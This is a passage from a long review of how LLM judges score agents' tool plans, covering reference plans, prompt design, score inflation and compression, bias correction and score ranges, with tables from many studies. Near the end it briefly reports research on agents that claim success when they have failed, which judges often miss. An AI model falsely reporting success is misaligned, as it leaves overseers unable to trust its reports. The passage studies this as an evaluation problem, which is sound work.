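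The researchers found 1,322 cases like this, but they searched only for cases where the correct plan had made Gemini too generous, so we can't tell from the count whether Gemini was more often too generous or too strict.

They also ran a clever control, in which they replaced the correct plan with one from a different request. The judges scored Llama-3.3-70B's plans:

| Judge and difficulty | Correct plan shown | Wrong plan shown | No plan shown |
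|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, easy | 90.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| Gemini, medium | 86.4% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini, hard | 78.9% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
| QwQ-32B, easy | 96.6% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| QwQ-32B, medium | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hard | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini anchors to whatever plan it sees, while QwQ-32B ignores one that makes no sense. It seems more likely that the content of the reference plan had little effect on Gemini's scores, because the wrong plan lowered its alignment no more than the right one did. If Gemini had scored plans against the wrong reference, its alignment should have collapsed, since plans for different requests share few tools or none.

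One possible cause is the wording of the rest of the prompt. The paper describes the two prompts as identical apart from the correct plan, but the printed versions differ in other ways. For example, only the prompt without the correct plan tells judges to accept any tool that plausibly helps. The control presumably kept the wording of the prompt with the correct plan, which would explain why right and wrong references had the same effect. This would be easy to test by keeping the instructions the same and changing only the reference.

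The results for QwQ-32B don't show much either way. In this table the correct plan barely helps it on medium and hard requests, so there's little benefit for a wrong plan to take away. (The main results have QwQ-32B at 87.5% on the same hard plans, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

### Changing the judge's instructions

The biggest improvements came from changing the prompt. The standard prompt defines each of four metrics and describes what earns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Verma and colleagues compared it with a free-form prompt that only names the metrics and asks for a score between 0 and 1 on each. Both prompts included the correct plan.

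When Qwen3-32B judged Llama-3.3-70B's plans, the detailed prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B's plans, it helped less:

| Difficulty | Detailed prompt | Free-form prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.0% | 86.1% | +3.9 |
| Medium | 84.8% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Hard | 77.2% | 78.1% | −0.8 |

The detailed prompt's advantage may not come from its definitions, because the prompt also tells judges to prefer full marks and to ignore argument values. Preferring full marks helps when the plans are good and hurts when they're bad. That would fit the results, since the advantage was largest on the best model's plans and disappeared on the worst model's hardest ones. But with only two pairings of judge and plan-writing model, other explanations are possible.

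A separate experiment changed just the starting score. Judges normally start from 1 and look for reasons to go lower. In the alternative prompt, they start from 0.5. The researchers tried this on hard requests without the correct plan and averaged the results over all six judges:

| Model that wrote the plans | Start from 1 | Start from 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 70.6% | 76.2% | +5.6 |
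| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 81.3% | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.5% | 80.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4% | 82.4% | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.3% | 84.7% | +0.4 |

For the two weakest models, this small change helped about as much as showing judges the correct plan, which brought the averages to 81.4% and 76.2%. This is probably the paper's most useful result for someone writing a judge prompt, since a judge that will see many bad plans shouldn't start by assuming each one is good.

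But plan quality doesn't explain everything. The program scores GPT-5.4's hard plans slightly below Llama-3.1-8B's, yet the new starting score made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's. Perhaps the program marks down GPT-5.4's plans for things that judges don't count as faults.

Other changes had very little effect on alignment. Turning QwQ-32B's step-by-step reasoning on or off never changed it by more than 0.3 points. In tests of two judges, changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed average alignment by at most 0.6 points.

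Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically for judging, rated each metric in a separate call, on a 1–5 scale with a written description for every score. Its alignment was mostly 20 to 30 points below the other judges', and lower than the full-marks judge's for every set of plans. It's an older and smaller model, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of the scale or the descriptions.

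### Where people disagree with the program

All of these results treat the program's scores as the right answer. The human check described in the last section covered 120 plans, all for hard requests, with 20 for each type of plan structure. Verma and colleagues deliberately included many flawed plans. The reviewers could see the program's scores, and they accepted 445 of the 480 (92.7%).

The reviewers accepted 97.5% of the sequence scores, almost as many as for coverage, but only 82.5% of the scores for parameter structure. Most of the rejected parameter scores were for plans with extra arguments. The program took off half a mark because the correct plan didn't use those arguments, but the tool's schema allowed them and the reviewers thought the plans were fine.

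This flaw hardly affects the main results. Only 0.83% of tool calls had extra arguments and no missing ones, and giving those calls full marks changed no judge's alignment by more than 0.1 points.

The researchers then replaced the 35 rejected scores with the reviewers' own and measured the judges again, with the correct plan in view:

| Judge | Alignment with the program | Alignment with people |
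|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 68.0% |

They recommend GPT-OSS-120B for developers who care most about agreement with people. But something is wrong with these figures. Changing 35 of 480 scores can move an average by at most 7.3 points, yet the averages for four of the six judges fell by more than that. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the ranking isn't a good basis for choosing a judge.

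### Human checks on other planning benchmarks

Other researchers have compared judges directly with people, on smaller sets of plans. Nathan and colleagues, who study agents that answer questions about customer calls, had people and Claude Sonnet 4 assess three versions of a plan for each of 80 queries. They counted how often the judge ranked two versions in the same order as the people did.

They tried putting all seven of their metrics in one prompt and giving each metric its own prompt, with and without the best plan for reference. The three metrics closest to coverage and relevance were:

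| Metric | One prompt, no reference | One prompt, reference | Separate prompts, no reference | Separate prompts, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query adherence (does the plan answer the whole query?) | 39.8% | 47.5% | 75.8% | 85.4% |
| Tool-usage completeness (does it use both data tools when both would help?) | 11.8% | 42.8% | 60.1% | 94.1% |
| Redundancy (does it avoid repeated or unused work?) | 53.0% | 56.3% | 85.6% | 88.9% |

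Separate prompts helped far more here than they seemed to in the experiments on essays and chatbot replies. Some of the benefit may come from extra detail, since each prompt has its own instructions and worked examples.

The reference also helped on all seven metrics, unlike in *AgentJudgeBench*. This is consistent with *Agent Planning Benchmark*, where the chosen judge matched people more often when it had reference answers. Tool-usage completeness gained a lot partly because its instructions define a fault by comparison with the best plan, so a judge without that plan lacks information it needs to apply them.

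These percentages are probably optimistic, because Nathan and colleagues tuned their judges on the same 80 queries. The percentages also measure only whether a judge ranks plans correctly, not whether its scores are right.

A second test measured absolute ratings. The judge was shown the best plan and sorted 80 plans into seven grades, from "Extremely Bad" to "Extremely Good". It gave the same grade as the human for 73 of them, and GPT-5 did so for 72. These grades are easier to get right than a freely chosen number because each corresponds to a range of overlap with the best plan. "Good", for instance, means an F1 above 75% and up to 85%.

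Two judges can both agree with people and still rank agents differently. When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each scored plans from 14 models on 50 new queries, their overall rankings of the models correlated at only 0.60.

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans for household tasks, such as opening a stuck jar without certain tools. These plans are written instructions for a person rather than lists of software calls, but the judging problem is similar. GPT-5.4 checked each plan against a list of constraints and identified any that the plan broke. Its answer exactly matched the majority of human annotators for 89.8% of 166 plans and was off by at most one constraint for 161.

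Three other models rated the plans from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5. The researchers compared the three models' average rating with human ratings of 240 final plans, each rated by one annotator. The human rating and the models' average were within a point of each other more than 80% of the time, and on six of the qualities they were identical for at least 60% of plans.

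The two exceptions were physical plausibility and effectiveness (whether the plan would accomplish the task). Effectiveness is the quality most like coverage. Some of the other qualities were also easier to agree on because nearly every plan scored well on them. For example, autonomy (whether a person could carry out the plan without outside help) averaged 4.98 out of 5.

GPT-5.4's job was also easier because it had a list of specific things to check. The judges rating effectiveness had to work out what the task required, as a judge of coverage must when it has only the request and the tools.

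## Score inflation, deflation and compression

The direction of a judge's errors matters because an inflated score can let a bad plan run, while a deflated one can hold back a good plan. One line describes most of these errors:

$$\text{judge score} = a + b \times \text{reference score} + \text{noise}$$

The noise is random and averages zero. A perfect judge has $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and no noise. The earlier judge that scored all five plans 2 points too high has $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. If $b$ is below 1, the judge compresses the scale, so the scores of good and bad plans are too close together.

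Suppose a judge has $a = 3$ and $b = 0.6$:

| Reference score | Judge's average score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | +2 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | −1 |

This judge inflates the scores of plans with reference scores below 7.5, which is $a/(1-b)$, and deflates the scores of plans above that point. Its average error is 3 − 0.4 × the average reference score, so it depends on the mix of plans. If one agent's plans have an average reference score of 4 and another's average 9, the judge scores the first agent 1.4 points too high on average and the second 0.6 points too low. This shrinks the gap between the two agents from 5 points to 3.

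Whether this judge is too lenient or too strict depends on the pass mark. Ignoring noise, a plan that deserves only 3.4 passes at a mark of 5, but a plan that deserves 8.2 fails at a mark of 8.

The same line applies to pass–fail judging. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. The judge's pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × the true share of right answers, so it overestimates accuracy when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%.

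Compression is hard to measure because errors in the reference scores can look like it. People who give a plan a 10 are sometimes too generous, so plans with a reference score of 10 deserve slightly less on average, and an accurate judge will seem to deflate them.

Sunkavalli ran into this problem with the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it on the strongest. To find out how much of this compression was real, Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays that two people had marked independently, grouped the essays by one person's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The compression remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth. So some compression is real, but a developer can't assume it will appear on new material.

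### Compression in clinical scores

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) looked for compression in how LLMs score a test for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock showing 11:10, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers used 597 drawings, about 100 at each score, to compare four LLMs with vision models they had trained on other scored drawings.

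GPT-5 did well by the usual measures, scoring 92% of drawings within a point of the reference, compared with 91% for the best trained model. But it did badly at both ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, it gave 57 a 1. Of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave just 3 of those 100 a 5.

Some error towards the middle is unavoidable, because errors at the end of a scale can only go that way. The comparison with the trained model is more informative. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. The slope of GPT-5's scores was lower by a small but real 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096).

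Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognise extreme cases but avoids giving extreme scores. Their results fit this explanation at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings worth 0 and to only 2 of those worth 1. The results don't fit it at the top, where GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings worth 4 and 22 worth 5. It seems to have had trouble telling 4s from 5s, perhaps because the prompt described them only as "reasonably accurate" and "accurate".

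Small errors near the pass mark mattered a great deal because the screening rule treats a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. GPT-5 correctly cleared 81% of the drawings that people scored 4 or 5, but Gemini cleared only 28%.

The researchers also tested two possible causes. The first was that the models lacked examples of each score, so they added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five per score:

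| GPT-5's prompt | Mean absolute error | Correct on drawings worth 0 | Correct on drawings worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical language | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The other possibility was that medical language made the models cautious. Removing it made the scores at the top much worse.

The same pattern of errors appeared on a separate set of drawings from Thailand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression is intrinsic to current models rather than caused by the prompt. This seems too strong, since adding examples more than doubled the number of correct 5s. A safer conclusion is that examples help a lot at one end of the scale and not much at the other.

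### How prompts and models change leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared judges built on 10 reasoning models. In one task, the judges used the correct answers to decide whether responses to 600 very hard exam questions were right. The researchers tested each model with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for 60 designs in total.

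The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and no design fell below 92.7%, but the kind of mistake they made varied. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one.

This sounds like an improvement, but the underlying counts are less encouraging. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts, and the published error totals and leniency rates imply these numbers:

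| Prompt | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 330 | 76 | 406 |
| Short, with 4 examples | 283 | 103 | 386 |
| Long, with 14 examples | 249 | 226 | 475 |

The long prompt prevented 81 false passes but caused 150 extra false fails. In the most striking case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency (the share of its errors that were false passes) fell from 82.6% to 28.9% only because its false fails rose from 4 to 54. Its false passes also rose slightly, from 19 to 22. A developer should therefore count both kinds of error instead of relying on the ratio between them.

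The long prompt may have made judges stricter because of its instructions rather than its length. Judges had to fail an answer for a single critical error, even if the final result looked plausible, and check the reasoning behind it. A long prompt with more forgiving rules might have made them more lenient.

Changing the model made an even bigger difference. Leniency was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the highest and lowest of the models, although their accuracy was similar (94.1% and 95.6%). In 3,600 verdicts each, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed about 208 wrong answers and failed 6 right ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed 65 and failed 93. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. Reasoning effort hardly affected accuracy or leniency.

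These figures could understate leniency because, for most questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' own majority verdict as the truth. A wrong answer that nearly every judge passed would therefore count as right.

In the other task, judges rated how positive or how toxic single sentences were, and the researchers compared these ratings with average human ratings on a 1–7 scale. Across 120 designs for each quality, the average absolute bias was only 0.11 points, or about 0.2 points on a 0–10 scale. Detailed prompts reduced the bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12, but changing only the numerical scale could shift it by as much as 0.93.

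Each model tended to rate both qualities too high or both too low. Averaging the scores of three judges built on different models reduced bias by more than a third, because some of their errors cancelled out. But rating a sentence's tone is much easier than working out which tools a request needs, so biases in plan ratings could well be larger.

### When judges are too generous and when they are too harsh

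The largest inflation seems to occur when a judge has to find what is wrong. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), LLM judges checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If half the feedback were valid, a judge with exactly those rates would report that about 85% of it was.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found milder score inflation. Four of its five judges scored answers higher than a human expert did, and the fifth scored them about 1 percentage point lower. Most rubric items described faults, so a judge that overlooked a fault gave the answer a higher score.

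Coverage has the same weakness, because a missing tool call is easy to overlook. The judges' instructions in *AgentJudgeBench* also encouraged generous scoring by making full marks the default.

LLM judges often score essays and expert work more harshly than humans do. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays below the human reference, by 23 to 189 points. Every judge scored all four sets of English essays lower than the two trained human raters did. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of three LLMs scored diagnoses about 1 point lower than human experts did on a 1–5 scale.

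Judges may score essays harshly partly because they penalise surface flaws that people forgive. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that judges consistently marked down grammar and conventions too much. It suggests that human raters adjust their expectations when they know something about the student, while a model without that information may grade against native-level English. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges scored essays with informal or non-native phrasing lower than humans did, but gave maths solutions nearly full marks regardless of wording.

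There are plenty of exceptions. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), GPT models generally gave higher marks than teachers on every criterion. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams* (2026) found both inflated and deflated scores, depending on the model and the school year. Two Gemini models were too harsh on 9th-grade essays but not on 12th-grade ones.

LLM judges can also be too harsh on agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that mark successful runs as failures because they rely too much on the last screenshot or apply a stricter standard of success than the benchmark does. A judge of tool plans could make the second mistake, for example by penalizing a plan for lacking a confirmation step that nobody asked for.

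*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a generous judge to be strict corrects its scores, using two university exams that human graders had marked twice. The strict instructions described the judge as a harsh teaching assistant and told it to award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for code that didn't run correctly.

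On a computer vision exam worth 35 points, the strict instructions made all 17 open-weight models less accurate. For 14 of them, the average error rose to at least 8 points, and three gave almost every student zero. On a machine learning exam worth about 65 points, 15 of the 17 had been too generous with neutral instructions. The strict instructions made seven models more accurate on that exam because the added harshness partly offset the generosity.

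The two rules about credit caused most of the deflation. Changing "harsh" to "fair" while keeping those rules made little difference, and one model still gave almost every plan a zero.

Commercial models were more stable, but they too needed different instructions for different exams. These are GPT-5.4's average errors, in exam points:

| Exam | Strict | Neutral | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 6.90 | 4.69 | 2.69 |
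| Machine learning | 5.11 | 4.30 | 8.30 |

Lenient instructions helped on the first exam because GPT-5.4 had been under-marking it by 4.45 points. On the second exam, they made it over-mark by 7.94 points. A developer should therefore measure a judge's bias on their own plans before prompting it to be stricter or more lenient.

Removing the correct solution from the prompt can also reverse the bias. On the computer vision exam, Gemini's Flash-Lite model went from scoring 1.78 points too low to scoring 3.30 points too high.

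### Correcting scores afterwards

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and adjust its scores. The simplest method is to subtract the average bias. In the illustration with $a = 3$ and $b = 0.6$, plans worth 4 on average get 1.4 points too many, so the developer subtracts 1.4 from every score. The average is now right, but a worthless plan still gets 1.6, and a perfect plan's score falls from 9 to 7.6. If the agent later improves until its plans are worth 9 on average, the corrected scores will average only 7.

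Inverting the line avoids these problems:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{judge score} - a}{b}$$

A judge score of 3 becomes 0, a 6 becomes 5 and a 9 becomes 10. Results outside the scale, such as 11.7 for a judge score of 10, need capping. The correction doesn't depend on the mix of plans, but it also divides the noise by $b$, so a random error of 1 point becomes 1.7 points. This matters less when averaging scores over many plans than when deciding about one.

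For single plans, it may be better to fit a line in the other direction, predicting the reference score from the judge's score. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) takes this approach. It reduces the typical error by pulling uncertain scores towards the average of the labelled examples. But the correction then depends on the mix of labelled plans again, so it can mislead if the new plans are much better or worse.

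For pass–fail verdicts, inverting the line gives

$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{judge's pass rate} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

where $f$ is the share of bad plans that the judge passes and $m$ is the share of good plans that it fails. With the earlier rates of 30% and 10%, a judge that passes 60% of plans implies a true rate of (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested both corrections in simulations where the share of right answers differed between the labelled examples and the test set. Inverting the line gave unbiased estimates, but subtracting the average difference didn't. The simulations assume that the judge's two error rates stay the same. If a better agent makes subtler mistakes, the judge may miss more of them, and then neither correction will be right.

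**How much labelled data it takes.** Both methods require human scores for a sample of plans. Sunkavalli tested corrections on essays outside the labelled sample, measuring root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses:

| Correction | Labelled essays | Error, out of 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average bias | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average bias | 30 | 162 |
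| Subtract the average bias | 100 | 160 |
| Linear rescaling | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the full distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 10 essays. The linear method was slightly better than subtraction, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Matching the full distribution did worse, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found rescaling unreliable below about 40 labelled items. Morandi estimates that a linear correction stops improving after roughly 30 to 50 examples. A more flexible neural method did better than the linear correction with 1,500 examples but had no advantage with 100. That experiment used an artificial judge and treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, so the numbers may not apply to real judges and human raters.

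About 50 to 100 labelled plans therefore seems a sensible start. They should include plenty of bad plans, because a sample of plans worth 7 to 10 shows little about how the judge scores a plan worth 0. Coverage and relevance need separate corrections, since a judge can be generous on one and harsh on the other.

Rescaling a judge's scores can't repair a wrong ranking. Plans that tied before still tie afterwards, and if the judge scored the worse of two plans higher, it stays higher. *Quantiles, Not Points* compared 17 methods on ratings of chatbot answers, summaries and other text. Most reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.494 both before and after.

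Subtracting a judge's bias can still leave many pass/fail errors. With a pass mark of 600, one of Sunkavalli's harshest judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Subtracting its bias cut that to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the mark.

For some agent failures, the judge's ranking itself is poor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed. It measured how often a judge could tell a true success from a false one when given one of each, where guessing would score 50%. On one benchmark, no judge or prompt exceeded 65%, and giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification didn't help. On another, Claude managed at most 37%, so it usually ranked the false success higher. A purpose-built detector reached 95% on the same data, so the runs did contain signs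 of failure.

A very flat line is almost as bad. If $b$ is 0.1, inverting the line turns a random error of 1 point into 10 points, the whole length of the scale. A low slope is a similar warning sign in Morandi's fit, which predicts the reference from the judge's score. When that slope is probably below about 0.3, he advises investigating the judge's prompt instead of continuing to correct its scores.

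## Whether a 0–10 range is a good choice

Correcting a judge's scores can't separate plans that it scored the same, so it matters how many scores the judge can choose from and how many it actually uses. One argument for 0–10 is that eleven levels allow finer distinctions than five or six, which should mean fewer ties. Another is that people are used to rating things out of ten.

How fine the distinctions can be depends on the request. Under the coverage formula, a plan for a request that needs two tools can only score 0, 5 or 10:

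| Tools needed | Possible coverage scores |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 7, 10 |
| 4 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |

A plan can't earn a coverage score of 1 or 9 unless the request needs at least seven tools. If a judge gives a 9 for a two-tool request, it's probably scoring an overall impression instead of counting tools.

A 0–10 scale works better here than a 0–5 scale because it distinguishes more finely between plans. If scores are rounded to whole numbers, plans with half, three-fifths and two-thirds of the needed tools get 5, 6 and 7 on a 0–10 scale, but all get 3 on a 0–5 scale.

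### Judges use only some of the numbers

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three LLM judges score 15,406 chatbot answers, about four per prompt, on several scales. To see how much of each scale the judges used, they calculated the effective number of levels:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers that get score $i$, and the sum is the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If a judge gives half of all plans an 8, a quarter a 5 and a quarter a 10, it uses three scores, but $D$ is 2.7.

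| Scale | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | How often the top-scored answer was also the reference's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

(The ranges cover the three judges. Picking answers at random would match the reference 36% of the time.)

In the study by Gondara and colleagues, each judge used at most 37 of the 101 numbers on the 0–100 scale. Multiples of five made up 74.7% to 99.6% of each judge's scores. More levels reduced ties and improved the choice of answer, but by much less than the number of levels suggests. The study didn't test 0–10, which would presumably fall between 1–5 and 0–100, and its reference scores came from GPT-4 rather than people.

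A judge may give two answers the same score but still prefer one when comparing them directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that when GPT-5 scored pairs of answers to the same prompt from 0 to 100, 67% of the pairs tied. When asked to directly compare 3,662 tied pairs where the reference preferred one answer, GPT-5 chose one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. So a developer choosing between two plans with equal scores could ask the judge to compare them. The comparison is worth running with the plans in both orders, because all three of Gondara and colleagues' judges favoured one position.

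Another way to break ties is to use the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that increasing the scale from 9 levels to 99 greatly reduced ties for most ways of turning these probabilities into a single score. The exception was taking the most likely score, which is roughly what an ordinary judge prompt does at low temperature. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives a fractional score on any scale, but not every provider exposes the probabilities.

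### Can a judge tell a 6 from a 7?

Judges often agree on roughly where an answer belongs but not on the exact number. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests when chatbots should disregard what they remember about a user, tried scales with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples. Its three judges all gave the same score 40.0% of the time on the 5-point scale and 13.3% on the 10-point scale. Some of that drop is inevitable because more options leave more room to disagree. Agreement within wider score buckets fell much less, from 70.0% to 63.3%.

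*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) looked at shorter scales for qualities such as coherence and naturalness. Moving from 3 to 5 points made the ratings modestly more reliable, but moving to 7 didn't consistently improve them further and sometimes made them worse.

Extra levels also help less if the judge only uses the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the better answer in a pair often scored above 8 on a 1–10 scale, and the worse one scored only slightly lower. The scores also changed between runs, so a one-point gap could easily disappear on a second run.

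### The direct comparison of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Li and colleagues tested the choice of range directly. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on all three ranges, with 25 items from each of six benchmarks. None of the items was a tool plan. Both the students and the LLM judges could give fractional scores.

These are the ICCs between the average human score and the average judge score:

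| Material | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–10 range came last in agreement with people, both overall and on five of the six benchmarks. It came first on MT-Bench, where judges rate open-ended answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Five of the six judges agreed least with people when using 0–10, while DeepSeek did worst on 0–100.

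The best evidence against 0–10 shows only a small effect. Converted to a 10-point scale, the average gap between judges and people was 1.11 points on 0–5, 1.22 on 0–10 and 1.15 on 0–100. The 0.11-point difference between 0–5 and 0–10 would hardly matter to a developer. The gap itself matters more, and it was larger for individual judges. On 0–10, GPT-4o was off by an average of 1.4 points and Mistral 7B by 2.2, so neither could reliably distinguish what people would score a 6 from what they would score a 7.

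The result may also have more to do with the people than with the judges. The human raters were least consistent with one another on 0–10, while the LLMs were most consistent on it. Most of the drop came from the six men:

| Agreement (ICC) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the men | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| Among the women | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Judges with the men | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
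| Judges with the women | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.818 |

A few raters who used the 0–10 scale in their own way could explain much of this result. The result also weakens the argument for choosing 0–10 because it is familiar, since being used to marks out of ten didn't make these raters more consistent.

Li and colleagues reran two judges, Llama and Gemini, at four temperatures each. The 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of these eight tests, and the 0–10 scale never did. Random variation in the judges' output is therefore a less likely explanation, but all eight tests used the same human ratings, so the result could still reflect a quirk of those raters.

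Finally, the study compared score ranges but let raters give fractions. Someone using 0–5 could still award a 3.5, so the results don't show that six levels are better than eleven.

### How far scores move when only the range changes

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested a wider variety of scales. GPT-5-mini answered questions from eight benchmarks and then scored its own answers on thirteen ranges, with no rubric. The ranges differed in width (such as 0–5 and 0–1000) and granularity. Some started above zero (such as 3–15), were symmetric around zero (−5 to 5) or had limits that weren't round numbers (0.74–1.48). The researchers converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale.

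Here is how 0–10 compared with 0–5:

| Benchmark | Average on 0–5 | Average on 0–10 | Answers that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 86.5 | 86.8 | 4.8% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 70.7 | 69.7 | 10.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 77.5 | 77.8 | 6.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 8.0% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 97.4 | 93.3 | 6.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2 | 81.4 | 20.0% |
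| WildBench (chat) | 85.3 | 81.9 | 13.7% |
| WritingBench (writing) | 89.9 | 84.5 | 9.0% |

On the 0–10 scale, the average score barely changed for maths and science, where answers are easy to check, but it fell by 2 to 5 points for code, instructions, chat and writing. A likely reason is that the 0–10 scale lets the judge mark down small flaws. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave full marks in 78.9% of cases across six of the benchmarks. On 0–10, an answer with a minor fault can get a 9, which converts to 90 instead of 100. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show which scale's scores were closer to the truth.

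Of these tasks, instruction-following is probably the most similar to coverage, since the judge has to check whether an answer meets several requirements. Individual scores also changed the most on this task.

Unusual limits changed the scores much more. On a range of 6.2–7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because it's a round number near the top, but 7.0 on that range converts to only 80 out of 100. The equally wide range of 6.0–7.0 didn't cause this problem. Telling the judge to give a perfect answer the maximum score almost fixed the problem on MATH-500, where the share of scores more than 10 points away from their 0–5 equivalents fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. It helped less on Arena-Hard, where the share fell from 97.1% to 71.6%. A 0–10 range already has round limits, which is a point in its favour.

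The effect of changing the range also depends on the judge. When Kim and colleagues switched from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 on the maths competition and science questions, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores changed by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Larger models' scores usually changed less, though not in every family.

GPT-5-mini ranked eight models in the same order on all six ranges that Kim and colleagues used to compare rankings, on both MATH-500 and Arena-Hard. But those rankings use scores averaged across 500 answers per benchmark. A developer who runs or blocks individual plans depends on single scores, which do change with the range.

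### Why doubling a 0–5 score doesn't give a 0–10 score

If the range were only a matter of units, a judge that gives a plan 4 out of 5 would also give it 8 out of 10. Li and colleagues checked this by rescaling each judge's scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculating the ICC between its 0–5 and 0–10 scores for the same items:

| Material | ICC between 0–5 and 0–10, average of six judges |
|---|---|
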